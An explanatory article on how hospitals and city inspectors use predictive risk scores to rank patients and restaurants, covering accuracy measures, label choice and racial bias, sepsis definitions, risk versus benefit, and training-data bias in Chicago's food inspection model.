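# Predictive models that decide which patients and inspections come first, and how they are overseen

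## What it means to rank patients or inspection sites by predicted risk

Risk ranking means ordering people or places by the estimated chance that something is wrong with them, or soon will be, so that staff with limited time check the most likely cases first. The estimate comes from a predictive model, which is a formula fitted to past cases. It turns what an organisation already knows about a patient or a restaurant into a number called a risk score. Hospitals use these models to identify patients who may be getting worse unnoticed. Public bodies use them for sites, which here means restaurants, buildings, water pipes and other assets that an inspector may visit.

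In January 2021 Stanford Hospital in California began sending alerts from the Epic Deterioration Index on a general medical unit, and by October it had extended them to four units. Epic Systems builds this predictive model, which hundreds of hospitals use, into its patient-record software. Every 15 minutes the model combines 31 measures from the patient's record into a score between 0 and 100. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) reports that when a score reached 65, an automatic message told the patient's nurse and physician to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. They did not have to take any particular action. The median patient stayed four days, long enough for the software to produce nearly 400 scores.

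City analysts in Chicago estimated each food establishment's probability of a critical violation so that inspectors could visit the most likely offenders first. A single critical violation, typically food at an unsafe temperature, is enough to fail an establishment, and about 15% of inspections find at least one. The City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting* reports that three dozen inspectors cover over 15,000 establishments, or nearly 470 each (which implies closer to 32 inspectors). The staffing figure dates from the mid-2010s. CBS News later counted 38 inspectors, and Food Safety News' *Chicago IG says 20 more public health inspectors in the works* (2017) reported a plan to reach about 60.

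### From a score to a decision

A risk score has no effect until somebody adds a rule for acting on it. Chicago's rule was to rank sites by score and inspect them from the highest down. How far down the list inspectors get depends on their capacity, the number of sites they can examine in a given time. Stanford's rule was a threshold. The software flags patients who score above it, and staff are supposed to respond.

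A ranked list and a risk threshold work differently when overall risk rises. Inspectors working from a list make a fixed number of visits, so if a heatwave raises the risk at every restaurant in the city, some restaurants with scores that would have led to a visit in a mild month are not inspected. With a fixed threshold, the workload grows instead, so a bad flu week on a ward produces more alerts for the same nurses. Managers can combine the two by setting the threshold to flag a chosen share of patients, which is the same as taking that share from the top of a ranked list.

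### Counting the right and wrong flags

In this example, 30 of 1,000 patients are deteriorating, and a model flags 60% of those 30 and 5% of the other 970. That 5% is 48.5 patients, which the table rounds down to 48.

| | Deteriorating | Not deteriorating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 48 (false positives) | 66 |
| Not flagged | 12 (false negatives) | 922 | 934 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

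Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model flags, here 18 of 30, or 60%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 922 of 970, or 95%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are real cases, here 18 of 66, or about 27%. A nurse who answers every flag will find nothing wrong nearly three times out of four, and 12 deteriorating patients will get no flag.

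The model's PPV is low despite its 95% specificity because deterioration is rare, so false positives can come from 970 patients and true positives from only 30. With the same sensitivity and specificity, a model screening 1,000 restaurants, 150 of which have a critical violation, would flag 90 real cases and about 43 others, a PPV of roughly 68%. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure here, since the model in the table is right about 940 patients in 1,000 and a model that never flagged anybody would be right about 970.

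The table's model is, if anything, slightly better than real ones. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six ward scores, ranging from a points system that needs no computer to a machine-learning model, across 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. In 4.6% of stays, the patient went from a ward to intensive care or died on the ward. At the stricter of two thresholds, the scores had sensitivities between 24% and 43% for an event within the next 24 hours, and PPVs between 14.5% and 23.3%. Rarity again explains part of the gap, since the published figures imply that only about 1% of individual readings came within a day of such an event.

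Unlike all of these measures, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. The table contains 30 × 970 = 29,100 possible pairs of a patient who deteriorates and one who does not. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven studies of the Epic Deterioration Index and found an AUROC of 0.79. A model with that AUROC would order about 23,000 of the 29,100 pairs correctly.

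The AUROC does not measure workload, so a model that scores well can still raise many false flags. Kotula, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, built a ward model with an AUROC of 0.87. When they set it to flag the top 5% of readings, its sensitivity was 52% and its PPV 12.5%, or seven false flags for every true one. At a cut-off of 15%, a closely similar version reached a sensitivity of 71%, but with three times as many flags and a PPV under 6%. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, call the AUROC (also known as the C-statistic) misleading for an event as rare as deterioration, which they put at 0.02 per patient-day. That seems right for a hospital deciding whether to switch alerts on. The AUROC is less misleading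 for a city working down a list, because inspectors use the order, though it still averages over the whole list and they may only see the top.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. *Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life*, a 2026 review of methods for forecasting equipment failure, gives a simple test. If each of 100 assets has a predicted 20% chance of failing within a month, about 20 should fail. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose the model in the table gave all 66 flagged patients a 54% chance of deteriorating, but only 27% of them did. Doubling every patient's predicted probability could produce this error without changing the order of the patients or the AUROC.

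How much it matters that scores are too high or too low depends on the rule for acting on them. If every score is twice what it should be, inspectors who start at the top of a list are unaffected, because the order stays the same. But a ward with a fixed threshold gets more alerts than it planned for, and a water company that budgets from predicted failures sets aside money for twice as many broken pipes as it will have. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) calls calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risk, "the Achilles heel of predictive analytics". *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores in heart surgery, attributes the nickname to how often developers leave calibration unchecked. A score on a scale from 0 to 100 should also not be read as a percentage chance of the outcome. In the Yale data, scores of 54 or more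 on the Epic index preceded intensive care or death within a day only 14.5% of the time.

### Hours on a ward, months in a city

Hospital alerts and inspection lists both exist because staff cannot attend to every case at once, and in both a wrong flag does harm beyond the wasted visit. Edelson and colleagues warn that a score with many false alarms may divert nursing attention and critical care beds from patients who need them more. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds Only 43.9% of Restaurants and Similar Establishments Received All Required* reports that in 2015 fewer than half of the city's high-risk establishments got the two required routine inspections, and estimates that the health department needed at least 56 more inspectors to comply.

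Hospital staff have much less time to act on a prediction than inspectors do. Stanford tested how well the index predicted trouble in its own patients 6 to 18 hours ahead, so an alert left unread overnight may have lost its value. A restaurant near the top of an inspection list can wait until next week. The Chicago rules call for inspecting high-risk establishments twice a year and low-risk ones once every two years, and an inspector planning a month's work has time to question the order that a night nurse doesn't have.

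The table treats each patient as having one score, but a patient whose score is refreshed 96 times a day has 96 chances a day to cross the alert threshold. At the more lenient threshold in the Yale comparison, 8.9% of readings on the Epic index were high enough to trigger an alert, but 33.5% of hospital stays included at least one such reading. Sensitivity also rose, from about 51% counted by reading to 82% counted by stay. A hospital that looks only at the per-reading figures will badly underestimate how many of its patients will set off an alert. *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices* argues more generally that conventional accuracy measures cannot show the burden of alarms from a score that keeps changing.

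Misses are easier to detect for some outcomes than for others. A patient who goes to intensive care leaves a record of it whether or not a nurse checked on them earlier, and people notice a burst water main without an inspector. But if nobody checks a restaurant's refrigerator, the city has no record of a critical violation such as food kept too warm, and the restaurant looks the same in the data as a clean one. Complaints reveal some of these violations. CBS News' *Several restaurants across Chicago have licenses suspended after failing health inspections* describes a 2026 closure in which inspectors documented a cockroach infestation while following up a complaint. However, customers can complain only about what they see or what makes them ill.

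In hospitals as well as cities, some of the people and places that staff wrongly pass over will never be counted as errors. Clinicians record a diagnosis of sepsis, which another Epic model predicts, only after they have considered it. Even a transfer to intensive care shows only that the patient deteriorated, not whether seeing the patient earlier would have prevented it.

### The case for prediction

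The best-known argument for using models this way is an economic one. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, observe that policy research concentrates on cause and effect, and that many decisions do not need it. A policymaker in a drought who is thinking of paying for a rain dance has to know whether dancing causes rain. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only has to know whether rain is likely. They write the value of a decision in two parts:

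dπ/dX₀ = (∂π/∂X₀)(Y) + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

Here X₀ is the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff. The expression (∂π/∂X₀)(Y) is the value of the action at a given outcome, so calculating it requires predicting Y. The remainder is the value of any change the action causes in Y, and estimating it requires causal evidence. An umbrella does not affect the weather, so the remainder is zero and the decision requires only a good forecast. Machine learning suits such problems because its methods are designed for low error on new cases, while standard regression is designed for unbiased estimates of each factor's effect.

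"Prediction Policy Problems" uses the example of hip and knee replacement among older Americans on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. On average, 4.2% of patients die between one and twelve months after surgery. The researchers fitted a model to 65,395 patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on another 32,695. Among the tenth with the highest predicted risk, 24% died in that period. In a simulation, giving those operations to eligible patients at median risk instead would avert 10,512 futile surgeries and redirect $158 million a year. Doctor visits for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk, which suggests that the patients at highest risk did not have more to gain from surgery.

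Health inspections, which Kleinberg and colleagues list among their other examples, fit well because a visit this morning does not change whether the restaurant's refrigerator was already too warm, and the visit is worth far more if it was. The fit is weaker over longer periods, because owners may behave differently once they learn how the city picks its targets, a response the paper raises. A ward alert is a harder case because it is meant to change the outcome the model predicts, so the causal part of the equation cannot be dropped. A risk score gives the hospital a sensible place to look, but the score does not show how much looking will help, since the patient with the highest score may be beyond help or may already have two doctors at the bedside.

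### Who waits

In the same simulation, averting those 10,512 futile operations would have meant postponing surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would not have died. More than three-quarters of the postponements would have been errors, and each error would have left a patient in pain for longer, even though the policy makes excellent sense on average.

Putting one site first puts another later, and usually nobody makes or records a decision about the one that waits. If inspectors can't reach every site, a low rank can mean no inspection at all. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Delivering Faster Results with Food Inspection Forecasting* presents Chicago's model as a way to find violations sooner, not to find more of them. That description holds if inspectors eventually reach every establishment, but they did not. Only 24.8% of low-risk establishments, such as bars, had their one required inspection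 in 2014 or 2015, which by the Inspector General's figures leaves about 3,270 with none in two years.

Staff who cannot examine everything follow some order, with or without a model, and whether or not they write it down. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Audit Finds Gaps in City's Air Pollution Permit and Inspections Program*, which covered air-quality inspections between 2015 and 2017, found no written guidance on how to put the highest-risk facilities first. It also found that the department met its own targets for inspection frequency less than half the time. Unlike an inspector's habits, a model's ranking can be saved and checked afterwards.

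Existing safeguards mostly assume an identifiable decision. *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, distinguishes adjudication, where duties to give reasons may call for more transparency, from enforcement, where agencies may have good grounds to disclose less so that regulated firms cannot game the system. Inspection lists are part of enforcement. The Conference's *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) acknowledged concern about the "full or partial displacement of human decision making and discretion" and cited practices from federal guidance that include "human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions made using AI".

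A place in a queue does not fit that wording well. The owner of a restaurant ranked 9,000th is unlikely to complain, because most owners are happy to be left alone. The customers bear the risk, but they do not know the list exists. On a hospital ward, the patient bears the risk, but a score of 64 at Stanford triggered no message to anyone, so neither the patient nor the nurse had a decision to question.

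## Choosing what the model should predict

Before a hospital can rank patients or a city can rank inspections, it has to choose an event for the model to predict, and that event is rarely the one it most wants to prevent. Chicago inspects restaurants to prevent illness, but doctors can seldom trace a stomach illness to one restaurant. The city has years of inspection results, so its model predicts critical violations instead. Hospitals want to prevent avoidable deaths, but a patient's record does not show whether a death was avoidable, so a ward model may predict any death or transfer to intensive care.

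A model's label is the recorded outcome it learns to predict. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, call the choice of label perhaps the most important decision in building a predictive algorithm. Sensitivity, PPV, AUROC and calibration cannot test that choice because they measure only how well predictions match the label, so a model can have an AUROC of 0.9 while predicting the wrong event.

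### Cost in place of need

Obermeyer and colleagues studied American programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. The help is expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who should get it. The researchers obtained one widely used product's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They also had diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims, so they could compare each score with how ill the patient turned out to be.

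The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctor, who considered whether to enrol them. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure than White patients with the same score.

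The software did not use race. The gap came from the label, which was the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The scores predicted cost about equally accurately for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to have average costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to care caused by poverty, discrimination, and lower trust in doctors. A model that predicted cost accurately would therefore understate how ill Black patients were.

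The researchers estimated how the gap affected enrolment by simulating its removal. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could have achieved that with a new model, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a model can only predict.

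Another experiment gives a better idea of what a hospital could achieve. The researchers trained three models that differed only in the label they predicted, then tested them on patients whose data were not used in training. The table gives the results for the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
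|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. The differences in accuracy are much smaller, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have had little warning. The cost model even looks like the sensible choice for a programme partly meant to save money. Doctors did not correct much of the bias. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

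When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 they were working on a better predictor for a future version of the product. The study covers software and patients from the mid-2010s, so its percentages are not estimates of bias in what hospitals use today.

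### Which sepsis?

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, is harder to measure than cost because official bodies and researchers define it differently. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested what difference the definition makes. They used the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which each customer trains on its own patients. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, trained the model on about 250,000 visits from 2023. The group then ran it on another 198,494 visits between March and August 2024, storing a new score every 15 minutes without showing the scores to clinicians.

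The researchers compared those scores with three definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3 is the usual choice for research, and the group had trained the model on it. Medicare uses SEP-1 to judge hospitals on their sepsis care. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses the Adult Sepsis Event to track sepsis nationally.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits that count as sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
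| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV, with sensitivity and specificity balanced | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning before onset | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The model and the patients are the same in every column. The model's AUROC is highest for SEP-1 sepsis, even though it was trained on Sepsis-3. Its PPV (also called precision) is highest for Sepsis-3, partly because more than twice as many visits meet that definition as meet SEP-1. The model gives the least warning for the Adult Sepsis Event, whose median onset is 1.7 hours after arrival, compared with 4.1 hours for Sepsis-3 and 5.8 for SEP-1.

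The definitions also differ on who has sepsis. Among 135,163 emergency visits that ended without admission to hospital, 374 met the Sepsis-3 definition and six met the CDC's Adult Sepsis Event definition. This is partly because the CDC's definition requires sustained antibiotic treatment, which is rarely on record for patients who go home the same day. An emergency department that used the CDC's definition would train its model to predict that almost nobody who goes home has sepsis.

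An earlier dispute about Epic's first sepsis model also concerned how sepsis was defined. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that researchers there found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Epic had identified sepsis cases from hospital billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the CDC, and excluded scores that came after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently. He considers billing codes too imprecise because hospitals and departments bill differently.

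The complaint about timing seems the more serious of the two. A model that learns to predict when a doctor will order antibiotics can score well without giving the doctor any new information. Changing the definition of sepsis does not entirely remove the problem, because Sepsis-3, as Dutta and colleagues applied it, dates onset from the first culture or antibiotic. SEP-1 relies instead on signs of inflammation and organ damage, so it depends less on what the doctor suspected. Epic released the second version of its model in November 2022, but the company reported that 125 health care organisations were still using the first in May 2025, compared with 78 using the second.

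### Risk is not benefit

Even with a label that captures exactly which patients are in danger, a hospital doesn't know which patients would benefit most from a visit. Inspectors have the same problem. The building most likely to burn may have old wiring that was legal when installed, and no violation that an inspector can order the owner to correct.

In this invented example, a doctor has time to see two of four patients before her shift ends. The table shows each patient's chance of dying this week with and without a visit.

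| Patient | Risk if not seen | Risk if seen | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with advanced cancer and no treatment left to try | 80% | 79% | 1 point |
| B, with an infection that nobody has noticed | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| C, with heart failure and two specialists at the bedside | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
| D, taking two drugs that are dangerous together | 15% | 5% | 10 points |

The patients rank A, B, C, D by risk and B, D, C, A by benefit. If the doctor sees the two at highest risk, A and B, she prevents 16 deaths on average over a hundred such shifts. Seeing B and D, who would benefit most, would prevent 25, and choosing two patients at random would prevent 14. The risk ranking is therefore barely better than random choice here. A more accurate risk model would not help her, because the risks in the table are already exactly right.

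Ranking patients by risk gives the right order when those at higher risk also gain more from being seen. If every visit cut a patient's risk by a quarter, for example, ranking by risk and ranking by benefit would give the same order. Extra-care programmes rely on a similar assumption. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that finding the patients who would gain most is a question of cause and effect, which health systems turn into a forecasting problem by assuming that patients with the greatest needs benefit most. That may be reasonable for most of a list. It is most doubtful near the top, the part that staff use, where some patients are beyond help or already have plenty of it.

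The benefit of a visit is the patient's chance of dying without it minus their chance of dying with it. This is harder to estimate than risk because staff see only one of the two outcomes for each patient. Comparing past patients who were visited with those who were not can be badly misleading, because staff go first to the patients who look worst. The visited patients may then die more often, which makes the visits look harmful. A hospital can avoid this by assigning some visits at random. Otherwise, it has to assume that its records capture everything that influenced where staff went.

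Estimating benefit also takes more data than estimating risk. By a standard calculation, a hospital needs about 860 patients to estimate a risk of 10% to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If a visit lowers that risk to 8%, estimating the difference with the same precision takes nearly 1,600 patients who had a visit and as many who did not, or about 3,100 in all. Even then, the margin of error is as large as the benefit. Ranking by benefit requires an estimate like this for each kind of patient.

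Organisations can get closer to ranking by benefit without estimating it directly. The avoidable-cost label in the cost study did this in part, because it counted only emergency visits and hospital stays, which better care might prevent. A fire department could predict violations that owners are able to correct instead of predicting fires, although it would then inspect some buildings that were never likely to burn. Chicago's label also covers problems that can be corrected, since an inspector who finds food at an unsafe temperature can do something about it. Hospital staff can also take patients like A off the list before ranking the others. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), a working paper, argues for going further and designing such systems around the intervention from the start. None of these measures shows that visits work, which would take a trial such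 as the one on fire inspections in Washington, DC.

### The objection to optimising a prediction

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that gaps like these are serious enough to put the whole approach in doubt. Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They collected 47 examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight closely. One of the eight is the health company Optum's ImpactPro, which they identify as the product in the cost study.

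They make seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The outcome that the model predicts may differ from the one that matters.
- The people the model scores may differ from those it learned from.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method.
- Models perform differently for different groups, and changes to the algorithm cannot fix this.
- Giving people a proper way to contest decisions would cost much of the money that the system was meant to save.
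- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

"Against Predictive Optimization" found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases it examined. It concludes that such systems should be presumed illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise, and offers 27 questions for the developer to answer.

Inspection lists fall outside the definition. Wang and colleagues exclude software that decides where to send police because it makes decisions about places, not individuals, and so does a ranking of restaurants or pipes. They add that a system outside the definition is not automatically legitimate. Several of the objections still apply to inspection lists, since a citation can be a poor measure of danger whether or not the model scores a person. A hospital's ranking of patients falls within the definition, though Wang and colleagues say their analysis applies less strongly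 when a human decision-maker treats the score as one factor among several.

For hospital patients, the cost study and the sepsis definitions support the objection about predicting the wrong outcome, and the four-patient example shows how a correct prediction can still lead a doctor to the wrong patient. The objection about unfamiliar patients also applies, and training the model locally, as Mass General Brigham did, only partly answers it. The limits of prediction seem less of a problem here. Wang and colleagues contrast social outcomes with more predictable physical and biological ones, and a patient's condition over the next few hours is closer to biology than whether a student will drop out, though they count Epic's first sepsis model among the failures. Patients also can't easily game a blood test. However, they have little chance to contest a low rank that nobody tells them about.

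Researchers disagree about whether the flaws can be fixed. Wang and colleagues hold that no technical change removes them, while Obermeyer and colleagues conclude from their work with the manufacturer that bias from a badly chosen label is fixable. The 84% reduction in bias is strong evidence that a better label can help greatly, though the new label was also a stand-in for need. The reduction does not answer the objection about groups, which rests partly on a mathematical result. If two groups have different underlying rates of an event, a calibrated model that makes any errors cannot in general give both the same false positive rate.

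Wang and colleagues also criticise the hip and knee replacement example that Kleinberg and colleagues used to argue for prediction. A patient who survives the year may still have severe complications, and one who knows the odds may want the operation anyway. Kleinberg and colleagues had found no sign that the patients at highest risk needed surgery more, but they compared averages, which could not show what any one patient would choose. Wang and colleagues concede that their objection is weaker if the model only identifies the riskiest 1% of patients.

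Defenders of ranking can reply that staff will follow some order anyway, so a ranking model should be compared with the alternatives. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if no alternative fixes its problems without causing other serious harm, and they suggest four alternatives. An organisation can change the model to meet particular objections, or expand the service so that fewer people have to wait. It can hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Or it can use broad categories that the public can understand and debate, as the United States did when it offered the first COVID-19 vaccines to groups such as health workers and older people.

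More nurses and inspectors would help, but a hospital still has to decide which patients to see tonight. Choosing them by lottery is hard to defend, because vital signs help show who is in danger. Fixed categories are a more serious alternative to predictive models, and Chicago already uses them to set how often it inspects each type of establishment. In a defence of predictive ranking that Wang and colleagues discuss, Johnson and Zhang argue that officials choose categories by intuition, leave their goals vague and never test whether the rules work. Wang and colleagues reply that agencies could test the rules, and that a simple formula staff can work out by hand is often about as accurate as machine learning.

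Ranking for attention is easier to defend than most of the systems that Wang and colleagues criticise, for two other reasons. First, they ask for more justification when a system imposes a burden, such as detention before trial, than when it offers an opportunity, and for most patients an extra visit from a nurse is closer to an opportunity. An inspection, however, is a burden for a restaurant owner. Second, they warn that a lender may wait years to learn whether its decisions worked, but a hospital ward gets many of its results within days and can run experiments much faster.

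A ranking is worth using if it improves on the order staff would otherwise follow by enough to justify its cost. Wang and colleagues report that they have found no problem in which an organisation could identify the best intervention without studying cause and effect. They may well be right, but a ranking can be worth using without being the best possible one. The size of the improvement depends on how closely benefit follows risk, and it seems reasonable to ask the developer, or the hospital that buys the model, for evidence of that. In the four-patient example, the ranking prevented two more deaths per hundred shifts than a random order.

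## Training data shaped by past inspections and treatment

The inspection records used to train Chicago's model include a violation only if an inspector visited the restaurant, noticed the problem and chose to cite it, so they reflect inspectors' habits as well as conditions in the kitchens. Hospital records have a related flaw because staff were trying to prevent the outcomes they recorded. A model trained on such records can reproduce past decisions and still look accurate, because analysts usually test it on more records of the same kind.

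### Chicago's test on past inspections

The city's analysts used logistic regression, which gives each fact about a visit a weight, adds up the weighted facts and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₆x₁₆

Each x is one of 16 variables and each b is its weight. Ten describe the restaurant, its neighbourhood and the weather: critical violations and serious violations at the last inspection, the time since that inspection, the age of the business licence, alcohol and tobacco licences, the day's high temperature, and nearby burglaries, sanitation complaints and requests for garbage carts. The other six show which of six groups the inspector belonged to.

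*Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) was the first independent review of the model, and was possible because the city had published its code and data. The analysts who built the model had fitted its weights to 17,075 routine inspections between September 2011 and April 2014, of which 14.1% found a critical violation. They tested the model on 1,637 inspections from September and October 2014.

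The test was a simulation. Inspectors worked through those two months in their normal order, without the model. Analysts then reordered the same visits from highest to lowest risk score, keeping the number of visits per day unchanged. Inspectors had found a critical violation on 258 of the 1,637 visits. They had made 141 of those visits (55%) in the first half of the period, compared with 178 (69%) in the simulated order and about half in a random order.

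On average, inspectors would have found each violation 7.4 days earlier. But the standard deviation was 25 days, so some restaurants with violations would have waited longer than they did. If the changes followed a bell curve, this would be true of nearly 40% of the restaurants with violations.

Other writers have mistaken the simulation for a live trial. Hartman (2020), in *Predictive Models for Food Code Violations*, a review for food safety professionals, reports that 69% of the inspections scheduled by the model found critical violations, compared with 55% of those scheduled in the usual way. In fact, about 16% of inspections found critical violations under either schedule, because the simulation only reordered the same inspections. Of the 258 violators, inspectors reached 55% by the halfway point and would have reached 69% by then using the model's schedule.

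### Which inspector came

To protect inspectors' privacy, the city sorted them into six groups with similar citation habits and named each after a colour. The table shows how much weight the model gives each group and how often that group's inspectors cited a critical violation. The last column comes from *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) and covers only restaurants that inspectors from at least two groups had visited.

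| Inspector group | Weight in the model | Citation rate, training data | Citation rate, shared restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 1.555 | 40.6% | 40.2% |
| Blue | 0.950 | 26.5% | 25.2% |
| Orange | 0.202 | 13.6% | 15.1% |
| Green | −0.244 | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| Yellow | −0.697 | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| Brown | −1.306 | 2.4% | 2.5% |

The inspector's group affects the score more than any other variable. If a restaurant's predicted chance of a critical violation is 14% with an inspector from the orange group, the same restaurant's chance would be 39% with a purple inspector and 3.5% with a brown one. By comparison, a restaurant that had both a critical and a serious violation at its last inspection has about twice the predicted odds of one that had neither.

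Kannan and colleagues describe the variable as the group that inspected the restaurant last. Singh and colleagues describe it as the group making the visit in question. The City of Chicago lists it as "Inspector assigned", so the second description is probably right. That creates a practical difficulty, because the city would have to choose an inspector before it could score the restaurant. Under either description, a restaurant's score depends on something its owner doesn't control.

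The purple group's higher citation rate does not seem to come from being sent to dirtier restaurants, because each group's rate at the shared restaurants is almost the same as its rate overall. Singh and colleagues also compared pairs of inspections at the same restaurant. It was much more common for a brown inspector to find nothing and a purple inspector then to cite a violation than the reverse. An inspector with a low citation rate is not necessarily careless, because inspectors have discretion, and some may show an owner how to fix a problem on the spot where others would write a citation.

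So the model's score in the simulation depended partly on predicting which inspectors write citations. The model moved all 99 restaurants linked to the purple group of inspectors into the first 234 visits, and 43 of the 99 had citations. If those citations were originally spread over the two months like the rest, moving them forward would add about 19 violations to the first half, compared with a net gain of 37 for the whole model. Some of that gain may be impossible in practice, because purple inspectors would have to make most of their visits at the start and then run out of work. They could take over other inspectors' restaurants, but nobody knows how many violations they would cite there.

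The inspectors also work in different parts of the city. Nearly 98% of the purple group's inspections were in the centre and on the North and Far North Sides. Singh and colleagues repeated the simulation over 16 periods of 60 days and found that the model's order moved inspections earlier in some regions by delaying them in others. In two of the nine regions, inspectors would have found violations at least 10 days later than the city average. Under the original schedule, all nine regions had fared about equally.

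Kannan and colleagues recommend dropping the inspector variable. When Singh and colleagues did this, the differences between inspector groups shrank but did not disappear, because other variables contain some of the same information. A restaurant's past citations, for example, depend partly on who visited it before. Singh and colleagues got more even results by keeping the model and using it only to reorder each group's own visits. This lost some of the speed but stopped the model from putting one inspector's restaurants ahead of another's.

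### Violations that come and go

Rearranging past visits also assumes that an inspector who found a violation on 20 October would have found it on 5 September. That may well be true of a broken sink but may not be true of warm food in a display case. The two most common critical violations concern food temperature and the equipment for storing food, and Kannan and colleagues found both more often in summer. To check whether this came from a change in which restaurants were inspected, they looked at 8,783 inspections of the 51 most common chains and found that these violations were also more common in warmer months within chains.

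After the health department began using the model in January 2015, several kinds of critical violation became more common in routine inspections. Kannan and colleagues give two reasons not to credit the model. First, if inspectors were catching problems earlier, inspections prompted by complaints should have found the same number of violations or fewer, but they also found more. Second, restaurants had opened and closed, and inspectors may have become stricter. Health department staff told the researchers that feedback from the state health department had led to changes in the inspection programme, which could explain the rise.

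A simpler reason for doubt is that the city intended the model to find violations sooner, not to find more of them. A rising citation rate is also ambiguous because inspections are supposed to make violations rarer.

### The outcomes nobody recorded

Every restaurant in Chicago's test had an inspection, so the test gives no information about restaurants that inspectors did not reach. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty, in which outcomes exist only for the cases somebody decided to examine or release. Their main example is bail, where only defendants whom a judge releases before trial can miss their court date. If a model would release someone the judge detained, the court's records can't show whether the model was right.

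Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest a partial solution to the testing problem that uses differences between judges. The analyst starts with the most lenient judge, whose records have the fewest gaps. The model ranks the defendants that judge released by risk, and the analyst removes the riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The analyst can then compare missed court dates among the remaining defendants with those among the defendants the stricter judge released. For inspections, the equivalent of the most lenient judge would be a district where inspectors visit nearly everything. The method works only if the decision-makers have similar cases, as they do when courts assign judges at random. Chicago's inspectors work in different neighbourhoods, so the city could not use the method without changing how it assigns visits.

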